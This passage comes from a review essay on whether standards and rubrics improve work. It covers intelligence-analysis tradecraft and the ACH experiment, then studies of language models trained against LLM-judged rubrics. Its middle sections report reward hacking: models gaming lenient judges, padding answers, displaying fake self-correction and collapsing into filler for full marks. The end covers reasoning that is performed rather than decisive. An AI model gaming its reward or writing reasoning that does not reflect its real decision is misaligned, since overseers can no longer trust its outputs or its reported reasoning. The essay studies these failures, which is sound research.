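Other critics say analysts followed these principles long before 2004, and that the standards are too broad and obvious to improve anyone's work. The London experiments count against the claim that the standards are obvious, because people shouldn't need practice to agree on how to apply an obvious standard. Another objection is that good analysis consists of insight and wisdom, which no list of criteria can capture.

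Thomas Fingar, who supervised the development of the standards, is one of their defenders. He said that data on thousands of reports showed the agencies were "getting better". Higher ratings alone can't show that analysis improved, because they would also rise if analysts had simply learned what evaluators look for.

Major James Kwoun argues in War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* that the US Army should adopt the standards because battlefield analysts under pressure fall back on what they already know. In one of his invented scenarios, an enemy has so far given upgraded tanks only to its elite divisions. Army analysts assume this will continue, spot four upgraded tanks and warn their commander that an elite division is arriving. In fact the tanks belong to an ordinary division, which has recently started to receive a few. If the analysts had written the assumption down, someone might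 have asked for it to be checked.

This familiar argument for a reminder is plausible. Kwoun calls the standards "a proven mechanism" for ensuring rigour, but he offers weak support for that claim. He cites a 2018 report by the Defense Department's inspector general that found uniformed analysts less proficient in tradecraft than civilian ones. That shows the Army was worse at following the standards, but not that following them makes analysts more accurate.

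Duffield, a Royal Air Force officer, doubts that the usual way of enforcing the standards can work close to the fighting. A unit may plan and carry out a mission in less than 24 hours, and its few analysts can't pass every report through a chain of reviewers. He would put more emphasis on accrediting the analysts themselves and give more weight to qualities other than rigour. Kwoun answers that the standards can stay the same while each unit enforces them in its own way. He points out that analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency apply them even to urgent one-paragraph notes. The two positions are fairly close, since both would relax the checking when time is short.

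### Analysts who fill in the matrix

The directive also tells analysts to use techniques that expose and reduce bias. Agencies teach structured techniques for this, but there is little evidence that they work. Marcoci and colleagues cite Coulthart's review of 12 techniques in an American government handbook. Researchers had studied only six of them, credible studies existed for only three, and only one of those three had worked consistently.

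Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best known of these methods. Richards Heuer, a pioneer in the field, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, because it doesn't help to choose between them. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it. The analyst then tests how much the conclusion depends on its assumptions and lists future events that would confirm it or count against it.

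Intelligence organisations recommended such methods even though nobody had rigorously tested them, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation that examined how analysts used ACH and whether it helped. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of training in ACH and were told to use it. The others worked however they liked.

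Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The problem gave each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, with figures for how common each was in every tribe. Dhami and colleagues calculated the correct probabilities as 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

An analyst had to use the population shares to get this right. The Conda made up 30% of the population and the Acanda only 5%. If all the tribes had been equally common, the same 12 facts would have made these two almost equally likely, at about one chance in three each.

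| What analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Drew a matrix | 25 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 who could be compared |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

An evaluator who looked for a matrix and a test of assumptions would have rated the trained analysts far higher, but they were hardly more likely to find the right answer. Nine of the 25 filled in a matrix and then reached a conclusion that didn't match it, though in a case file the matrix would look like the basis for the judgment.

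The nine may still have taken the exercise seriously. ACH has no way to include population shares and ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis, so an analyst might have good reason to overrule it. Just five of the trained analysts followed its rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues think counting both is often better because it uses all the information. Even when a conclusion matches the matrix, the matrix may not have influenced it, since an analyst can choose the marks to suit a favoured hypothesis.

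The training may have had some benefits. Trained analysts paid more attention to which evidence helped tell the tribes apart. Eighteen of them listed future observations that would bear on their conclusion, and these were as likely to count against it as to support it. But nobody asked the untrained group for such a list, so the experiment doesn't show that ACH caused this balance.

Real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages, but Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH should, if anything, do better on a tidy problem than on a messy one. This is reasonable, though a matrix might be more useful when an analyst has to keep track of hundreds of documents. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

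*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* suggests that analysts may benefit from a matrix with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of the usual arrangement. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that agencies adopted their tradecraft because respected insiders endorsed it, and that some of today's best practices may be making analysis worse.

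### Reports drafted by AI

Software can now write much of what the standards require. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, the American intelligence analyst McMahon (2024) considers what an AI tool would have to do to meet the standards on distinctions and alternatives. McMahon describes conditions for a test but reports no results.

His first set of conditions concerns the text the tool writes. The tool should cite its sources, quote them exactly and separate facts from interpretation. If a surveillance team saw a suspected spy drive through red lights, for example, the tool should report that before suggesting that he was trying to lose them. Any alternative it offers should be plausible, and it should explain why that alternative is less convincing than the main judgment. A language model can produce text like this on request, even if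 the user has already told it which conclusion to reach.

McMahon also says the tool should revise its findings when new information undermines an assumption, a condition that is harder to meet with good formatting. If a later surveillance report shows that someone else was driving the car, the tool should stop treating the red lights as evidence about the suspect. An evaluator could add the new report and rerun the analysis to test whether the evidence affects the conclusion.

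McMahon also proposes adding to the directive a requirement that analysts who use generative AI rely on their own judgment and be able to explain their reasoning. He cites studies in which some workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. An analyst who had done the same could still appear to follow the rule by repeating the tool's reasons. It would be more revealing to ask the analyst in person, without access to the draft, what would change the conclusion.

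The article in The Cipher Brief is more hopeful. It points out that testing a conclusion against rival hypotheses used to take much time and labour, and that AI tools can now do it on a large scale. This could improve analysis if analysts read the results before they commit to a conclusion. But the same tools can also disguise boilerplate by adding local detail. A rater who catches pasted sentences today would have much more trouble catching an alternative hypothesis that a model wrote for each report.

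The article also recommends that the standards cover the data given to AI tools, the choice of model and a record of the prompts. Unlike a finished report, a timestamped prompt log would give evaluators evidence of whether the analyst asked for alternatives before or after writing the main judgment. An analyst who knew about the log could ask for alternatives first just for appearances, so evaluators would learn most from logs that analysts didn't expect them to read.

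## Language models trained against rubrics

Researchers can train a small language model against a rubric in a day or two and grade its answers at every stage. They can't run that kind of experiment on a hospital or an intelligence agency. The rubrics in these experiments mostly list what a good answer should contain, though the ones for mathematics also score the reasoning.

### One training step

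Take a medical question with a rubric of five equally weighted criteria. The model writes several answers, typically 8 or 16. An LLM judge marks every answer against the rubric, which gives each one a score, R. The most common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

A is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, then moves on to other questions.

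Suppose the model writes four answers, which meet 2, 3, 3 and 4 of the criteria. They score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If the judge wrongly credits the second answer with one more criterion, that answer's advantage rises from 0 to 0.9, while the advantage of the third answer, which is just as good, drops to −0.3. The mistake makes the model more likely to write like the second answer and less likely to write like the third.

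### Credit for missing content

Reward hacking means raising the reward while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls. Mahmoud and colleagues set out to measure how much of a rising score comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used a weak, cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. The panel's marks did not affect training.

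Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge has started to credit it since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. For example, suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the one worth 3 and one of those worth 1. The exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. If a single panel member had accepted the criterion worth 3, the rate would have been 10%.

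| | Exploitation rate under the weak judge | Under the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel was rejecting nearly two-thirds of the new credit. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

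Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained under the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the model trained under the strong judge reached about 0.32 and stayed there. The drop is small, but it happened while the training score was still rising.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the strong training judge agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15% to 21% may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges. Such disagreement can't easily explain the rise under the weak judge, because the same panel marked the answers throughout.

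The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred things that weren't in the answer, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. The most common mistake was to credit a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part, although the judge's instructions were to reject such answers. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

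*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which the judge rewards an answer that contains none of the required content. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gives it the point.

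One experiment tested how often judges award credit for content that is missing. It took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had another model delete everything that satisfied one criterion. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the point 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When the model deleted only generic statements, the two judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their awards. Deleting the content that the criterion asked for therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's award rate by only 11 percentage points more than deleting padding did. The model that made the deletions may sometimes have left enough behind to deserve the point, so the true rates of vacuous credit could be somewhat lower.

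Fan and Yoon's remedy is to revise the criteria as the model's errors come to light. Their method pauses training at intervals and uses the model's recent answers to find criteria that are too loosely worded. "Considers the patient's location", for example, might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on held-out cases and leaves the original requirement unchanged. Criteria that the model often fails also gain weight, within limits that keep optional criteria from outweighing essential ones. Between revisions, the judge separately scores whether the answer meets each criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether it supports its claims, and only the lowest of the three scores counts.

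This method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points compared with training under a fixed judge. Gains on the harder HealthBench questions were smaller, at about 2.5 to 3.2 points. The method also trains on pairs of questions that differ in one fact and rewards answers from which a small model can recover the key facts, so the overall gains don't show how much the revisions contributed.

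Developers who can't afford a panel may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. This gap narrows as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at roughly the point where the panel's score peaked, while the judge's own score did not indicate that peak.

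In the same tests, showing an untrained model the medical rubric helped much more than training a model with thousands of rewards based on it. With the rubric, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel, far above any score the model trained under the weak judge reached without seeing the rubric.

### Better scores for worse answers

An accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric omits things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained under the strong judge with the base model it was trained from. Panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

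On seven-point scales, the rubric-free judges rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. Its answers had become nearly three times as long. With a stronger training judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

The rubric-free judges' instructions favoured the base model's shorter answers. The judges had to score conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard seems fair for medical advice, but doctors might have given completeness more weight, and none compared these pairs.

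Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics cause the problem. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether a claim is true, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

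Rubric writers can easily list the facts and warnings an answer should include, but they can't list every way it might mislead. In HealthBench, criteria that check whether an answer includes something carry 76.1% of the weight.

This explanation fits the multitask model, in which effort moves to whatever the employer measures, but the evidence for it is correlational. As training went on, the model's answers met more presence-based criteria, grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train the same model on a rubric that gave accuracy more weight to see whether the decline in accuracy disappeared. They also ran each configuration only once, so chance could explain some of the differences between runs.

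### Easy points in place of the key decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to compensation, in which easy points make up for a missed critical item. Suppose a rubric about a feverish baby gives 5 points for correctly telling the parent whether to go to hospital and 1 point for each of ten minor items, such as a reminder about fluids. An answer that gets the hospital decision right and includes four minor items scores 9/15, or 0.60. An answer that omits the decision but includes all ten minor items scores 10/15, or 0.67. A small model often gets the decision wrong but can include the minor items every time, so training favours the minor items.

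Before training any model, the researchers checked for this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless rewording could change it. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its main advice and gaining a technical term. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test made almost no difference to the score.

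Training had the effect expected from these edits. Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors wrote to test whether an answer gets the decision right for the user. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One of them required the model not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

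The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group worth 6 points contains the reminder about fluids, which the model can always include, and two harder criteria, each of which it meets half the time. Including the reminder is worth 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 points on average. Meeting one of the harder criteria is worth 6 × 0.5 = 3 points on average, so the model now gains more from the harder work. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points under a condition such as delaying urgent care.

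| Training reward | Score on getting the decision right | Score on ordinary rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so the way criteria combine must matter, and gaps in the rubric can't explain everything. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for much of the remaining two-thirds. The two explanations are compatible, since presence-based criteria supply easy points and adding up the scores lets those points replace harder ones.

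The results don't favour strict grouping in particular. A judge that gave one overall score for the whole rubric did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that allowed partial credit within groups. The improvement seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, so the results aren't good evidence for the weakest-link rule.

Plain imitation did even better in medicine. A model trained to copy example answers that came with the rubrics scored 66.3 on getting the decision right and did about as well as ProRubric on the ordinary rubrics. But it lost 5 points on a hard test of science questions, and a larger model trained the same way lost 12.

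Adding up the scores lowered marks for appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the paper leaves open. Language models did all of this marking, including against the doctors' criteria.

### Rewards for visible effort

Rubrics for mathematics can reward signs of careful work, such as checking a result, even when these don't improve the answer. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained with one rubric score for each whole answer. The model made 960 attempts at problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. It looped in 48.1% of them, which the researchers defined as restarting the solution, repeating headings or paragraphs, or using more than 20 phrases of self-correction. They attribute the looping to a rubric score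 that rewards visible self-correction.

The trained model looped in 48.1% of its attempts, compared with 56.8% for the base model by the same definition. But the trained model used an average of 25.4 self-correction phrases per answer, up from 0.9 for the base model. Training seems to have replaced ordinary repetition with repeated rechecking. Looping answers were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the rest, although harder problems may have caused some of the loops.

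The model trained on whole-answer rubric scores made more of a display of effort, but it was also slightly more accurate. It averaged 69.0% across six mathematics tests, compared with 67.3% for the best method that rewarded only right answers.

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a much worse outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems with a judge's score for the reasoning as the only reward. The judge had a reference solution and gave 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for largely correct reasoning and 1 for fully correct reasoning. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. Answers then became much longer without becoming more accurate. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's average score reached 1.0. By then the model was writing memorised filler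 unrelated to the question.

This is an extreme case of ritual compliance, and it was probably self-reinforcing. Once the judge gave an overlong wrong answer some credit, GRPO could give that answer a positive advantage, which led to more overlong answers and more chances for the judge to make the same mistake.

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to reward good reasoning only when the answer is right. They calculate one advantage for correctness and another for reasoning, and they compare the reasoning only among correct answers, so a wrong answer can't gain anything by looking thorough. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and the judge scores their reasoning 1 and 0.5. Correctness gives each right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1. The reasoning advantage then adds 1 to the better-reasoned right answer and subtracts 1 from the other, so the totals are 2, 0, −1 and −1.

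Accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 51.3% with this method and at 46.3% when training rewarded only correctness. Part of the gain probably comes from questions the model already answers correctly every time. When only correctness is rewarded, all of those answers get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. With this method, differences in reasoning still affect the reward. Multiplying the reasoning score by correctness also prevented the collapse, but accuracy peaked at only 46.7%.

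Xie and colleagues went further and gave credit to individual steps. A single score for the whole answer rewards wrong steps in a correct solution and penalises right steps in an incorrect one. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, 18.2% of the steps in correct solutions were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in incorrect solutions were right. Under their method, the model numbers its steps and the judge links each criterion to one of them. Software compares that step with the same-numbered step in other answers and applies the resulting credit only to that step's text. The final answer earns a separate reward.

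Looping fell from 48.1% to 26.5%, and average accuracy rose from 69.0% to 72.5%. The model still used nearly 15 self-correction phrases per answer. Accuracy was 72.1% when Xie and colleagues merged the reward for the final answer with the rubric score, so keeping the two separate contributed little. Removing the comparison between steps, however, lowered accuracy to 56.8%.

### Leaving out criteria at random

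Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across thousands of questions. A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can get that point each time, whatever the summary contains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the reward for such habits by leaving out a different random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Within a step, all answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

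On average, each answer's advantage changes only in scale. But it becomes much less predictable for answers that stand out on only one criterion, while it stays fairly steady for answers that are better in many ways. Yang and colleagues think this discourages shortcuts, though they describe it as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

Vague criteria may work on people by making them prepare for any objection. The method can't work that way on a model, because the model isn't shown the rubric during training in either case.

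Yang and colleagues used a weaker judge for training and a stronger one to check the results. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for Qwen3-8B on science questions peaked near step 200 and then fell 21.5 points by step 600. With about half the criteria left out, it fell 16.4 points. Leaving out half the criteria raised the average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. Leaving them out made no difference in medicine for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters.

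Stopping training earlier would have worked better than randomly omitting criteria. The science model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, ten points above the average score late in training when half the criteria were omitted. The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much to run, but a developer needs it only for occasional checks. Random omission is more useful to developers who can't use a stronger judge to decide when to stop.

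Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement is absent from only a quarter of training steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together and report a further improvement.

### Rubrics that improved reasoning

Rewarding only right answers also has problems. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions in which a model fails several times and then states the correct answer without a valid derivation. The researchers call these jumps "miracle steps" and suspect that the model has memorised the answer. When they made a model answer without showing any work, the correct answer was among its leading guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flawed solution.

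Researchers trained one version of Qwen3-4B with a reward for each correct final answer, and another with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution, based on a rubric written for that problem. Both versions trained on about 9,000 mathematics problems. The rubric-trained version made 50 miracle steps, in which a solution jumps to the correct answer without a valid derivation, compared with 175 for the version rewarded for correct answers. It also failed less often to check conditions, such as ruling out zero before dividing by x (113 failures compared with 232). However, it made more errors that didn't affect the final answer (118 compared with 67), perhaps because its solutions were longer and left more room for small mistakes.

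The biggest improvement was on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and sound reasoning. The share solved rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from 8 problems to about 19.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, graded the examples used to train the judge and decided which solutions were sound, so the rubric-trained model might have learned to write solutions that Gemini would accept even if they were unsound. To test for this, the researchers had people check about 860 of Gemini's verdicts. Gemini agreed with the human checkers about 88% of the time for both versions of the model, and it was no more likely to accept faulty reasoning from the rubric-trained version than from the other.

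Unlike the medical rubrics, these penalise invalid links between steps and general claims without enough evidence, so a model can't satisfy them just by adding a paragraph. The judge was a model trained specifically to apply them, but 17.6% of the solutions that earned its top score still reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Outside mathematics, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) compared checklists tailored to each instruction with reward models, which give an answer a single overall score, and concluded that the checklists worked better. Following an instruction often means including what the user asked for, so criteria that check whether something is present probably measure it better than they measure medical judgment.

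### Whether rubrics need checkable answers

The strongest evidence for process rubrics comes from mathematics, where researchers know the right answers. Tan and colleagues' method requires those answers, because it separates correct responses from incorrect ones before comparing their reasoning. Known answers also help when writing rubrics. The researchers who studied miracle steps discarded problems that Gemini got wrong, since it was unlikely to write good criteria for them.

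But giving the judge a correct solution doesn't guarantee good results. In Tan and colleagues' failed run, the judge had one and still gave full marks to filler. The reward also doesn't always have to depend directly on the final answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, training with a rubric score alone improved both accuracy and reasoning.

The two experiments may have ended differently because one used detailed criteria for each problem and a specially trained judge, while the other used a general three-level scale. Training length may matter just as much. The rubric-trained model that produced fewer miracle steps was trained for only 200 training steps, and Tan and colleagues' model was also still improving at that point. This comparison is rough, because a training step may not cover the same number of problems in both experiments. Training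 the first model for several times as long would show whether its better rubric prevents a collapse or only delays one.

On tasks without an answer key, the remedies have mostly limited the damage. With ProRubric, the medical model still scored much lower on making the right decision than it had before training, and random omission slowed the late decline but didn't stop it. Writing is an exception, because it improved under ordinary summed scores even though it has no answer key.

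The difference may depend on how easily a model can earn points without adding substance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that in medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as much as adding real substance, but in writing and science it had no detectable benefit. If how easily points can be earned this way is the main cause, a rubric can still be useful in a field without checkable answers, as long as its criteria are hard to meet without adding substance.

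Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Using larger models may not remove the problem, since exploitation grew at a similar rate in all three sizes that Mahmoud and colleagues tested. Larger models may also gain more from a good design. Tan and colleagues' method raised mathematics scores by an average of 2.1 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.9 points for one with 14 billion.

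A model trained to write memos about scanners would have no answer key, and it could meet most of the five criteria by naming something. Given the prices, software can still check parts of the memo, such as whether buying becomes cheaper than leasing above 3,000 scans a year. A developer could give points for the stated reasons only when the memo's calculation is correct, much as Tan and colleagues reward reasoning only when the answer is right. The model would then have to get its arithmetic right to earn those points, but it could still recommend buying regardless of the result.

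## Whether a model's written reasoning affects its decision

Some language models rank the risks in a simple decision correctly and then often choose against their own ranking.

### Correct risks and a contrary choice

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtectionBench, a set of 285 short dilemmas that each involve an object and a person or animal. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-reader falls in. The model can lead the dog out first or pick up the e-reader first, and the other stays in the water for another minute. Waiting would put the dog in almost no danger but might ruin the e-reader.

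On their lowest reasoning settings, nine models dealt with the person or animal first in 7% to 79% of their answers, depending on the model. Four human raters always chose the object, but the researchers had considered reviewers' preference for the object when selecting the dilemmas.

Two controls tested whether the models could compare the damage at all. In one, the researchers replaced the living thing with something sturdy, such as a rubber ball falling beside a porcelain cup. Every model protected the fragile object in at least 85% of its answers. In the other, they reversed which one was in danger, so that a cat fell from a high balcony while the cup fell towards a padded box. Every model chose the person or animal in at least 85% of its answers. Each control had only ten prompts, but the models could clearly compare the damage in these scenes.

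The models might still have misjudged the risks in the original dilemmas. To check, Li and colleagues picked eight scenes in which models often chose the person or animal, and asked about the risk to each side separately before asking for a decision. When Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, reasoned before answering, it ranked the risks correctly in all 64 conversations. It then chose the person or animal in 37 of them (58%).

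That rate is high partly because of how the researchers picked the scenes. On all 285 dilemmas, without the preliminary questions, the same model chose the living thing in 28% of its answers. Even on the selected scenes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went against its own ranking in less than 4% of the conversations in which it had ranked the risks correctly.

Choosing against the ranking isn't an error in itself. The ranking concerns physical damage, but a decision also depends on how much each side matters. Someone who thinks that even a slight risk to a child outweighs a ruined camera can rank the risks correctly and still move the child first. Li and colleagues don't treat saving the object as the morally right answer. A risk can also influence a decision without determining it. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B chose the living thing in 47% of the original dilemmas but in nearly all of its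 answers when the living thing was in greater danger, so the risks did affect its choices.

Still, an evaluator who read only the risk assessments would have wrongly predicted the decision in more than half of the 64 conversations. All 64 would have received full marks under a criterion that rewards naming the right risks.

### Which sentences changed the choice

To measure how much a written ranking influences a model's choice, Li and colleagues took 96 conversations per model in which the model had ranked the risks correctly, and replaced the ranking with neutral text of the same length. They left the facts of the scene and the final question unchanged. Because any edit might affect the answer, they also tried a version that reworded the ranking but kept its meaning.

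| Share of answers that chose the object | Ranking kept | Ranking reworded | Ranking removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots3-note-prev | 97.1% | 91.4% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.8% | 38.8% | 45.8% |

Without the ranking, dots3-note-prev, a 280-billion-parameter model, chose the object 15.63 percentage points less often. Rewording alone accounted for nearly 6 of those points, so a better estimate of the ranking's effect is about 10 points.

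For Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers detected no effect from removing the written ranking. The model's choice of the object rose by about 6 points without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 21. This doesn't show that the model ignored the risks, because it could still work out the danger from the description of the scene.

Other sentences had much more influence. The models' reasoning often contained a general rule, such as "human safety takes priority". Li and colleagues inserted such a rule into reasoning a model had already begun. Compared with a neutral sentence, the rule raised the share of answers that chose the living thing by 19 to 38 percentage points across four models. A reminder that the object was in more danger moved choices toward the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points.

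The comparison is a little unfair because the rule, unlike the reminder, practically names the option to choose. But in three Qwen models, removing rules the models had written themselves also lowered the share by 10 to 15 points.

Later parts of the reasoning also affected the model's answers. On the eight selected scenes, Qwen3.5-27B chose the living thing in 66% of its answers after completing its reasoning. When the researchers cut the same reasoning short after 64, 128 or 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model answer, the share fell to between 28% and 38%. This model's written reasoning therefore changed many of its choices, probably through the general rule more than through the ranking of risks. A criterion that checked only whether the reasoning mentioned risks would have rewarded the part that probably had less influence.

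### Measuring when an answer settles

Multiple-choice questions allow more precise measurements because researchers can track how early a model's final answer becomes predictable. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used them to study performative reasoning, in which a model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as if the question were open. The researchers collected reasoning from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics.

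Boppana and colleagues tried to predict, at many points in each piece of reasoning, which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct. One method used probes, small programs that make predictions from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). They trained the probes on stretches of reasoning of random length. Simple probes that used only one position in the text did little better than guessing, but probes that combined all the positions so far worked well.

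In another method, the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced the model to pick an option immediately. They also gave the text so far to a different language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to report which option, if any, the first model had committed to in its reasoning. Gemini had only the evidence that someone grading written reasoning would have.

On the recall questions, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the reader caught up later. On the hard science questions, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates.

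Boppana and colleagues summarise this in a performativity rate, which compares how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rise during the reasoning. In a simplified example, the probe's accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.95 while the reader's rises from 0.40 to 0.95. The increases are 0.05 and 0.55, so the rate is the difference, 0.50. If both rise by 0.50, the rate is 0.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. The rate is a difference between two slopes, so 0.417 doesn't mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was for show. The rate can also miss some empty reasoning. If a model settled on an answer early but never revealed it in its text, the gap would never close and the rate would be near zero.

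Two cases illustrate what the rate is meant to measure. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe gave the final answer a probability above 90% throughout. On a question about what a line of Python 3 would print, the probe's first prediction was an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 the model's reasoning turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

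Stopping early also did little harm to accuracy on the recall questions. When the researchers took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, they cut the text by 80% and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

A question's difficulty also depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could predict the final answer earlier in larger models, and smaller models' reasoning on the same recall questions was less performative. Stronger models may therefore reason more performatively on problems that older models had to work out.

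### Backtracking and changes of mind

According to the abstract of *Reasoning Theater*, backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively in responses where the probes show large shifts in belief. This would suggest that phrases announcing a change of mind are not just padding, but the paper's detailed results support a weaker claim.

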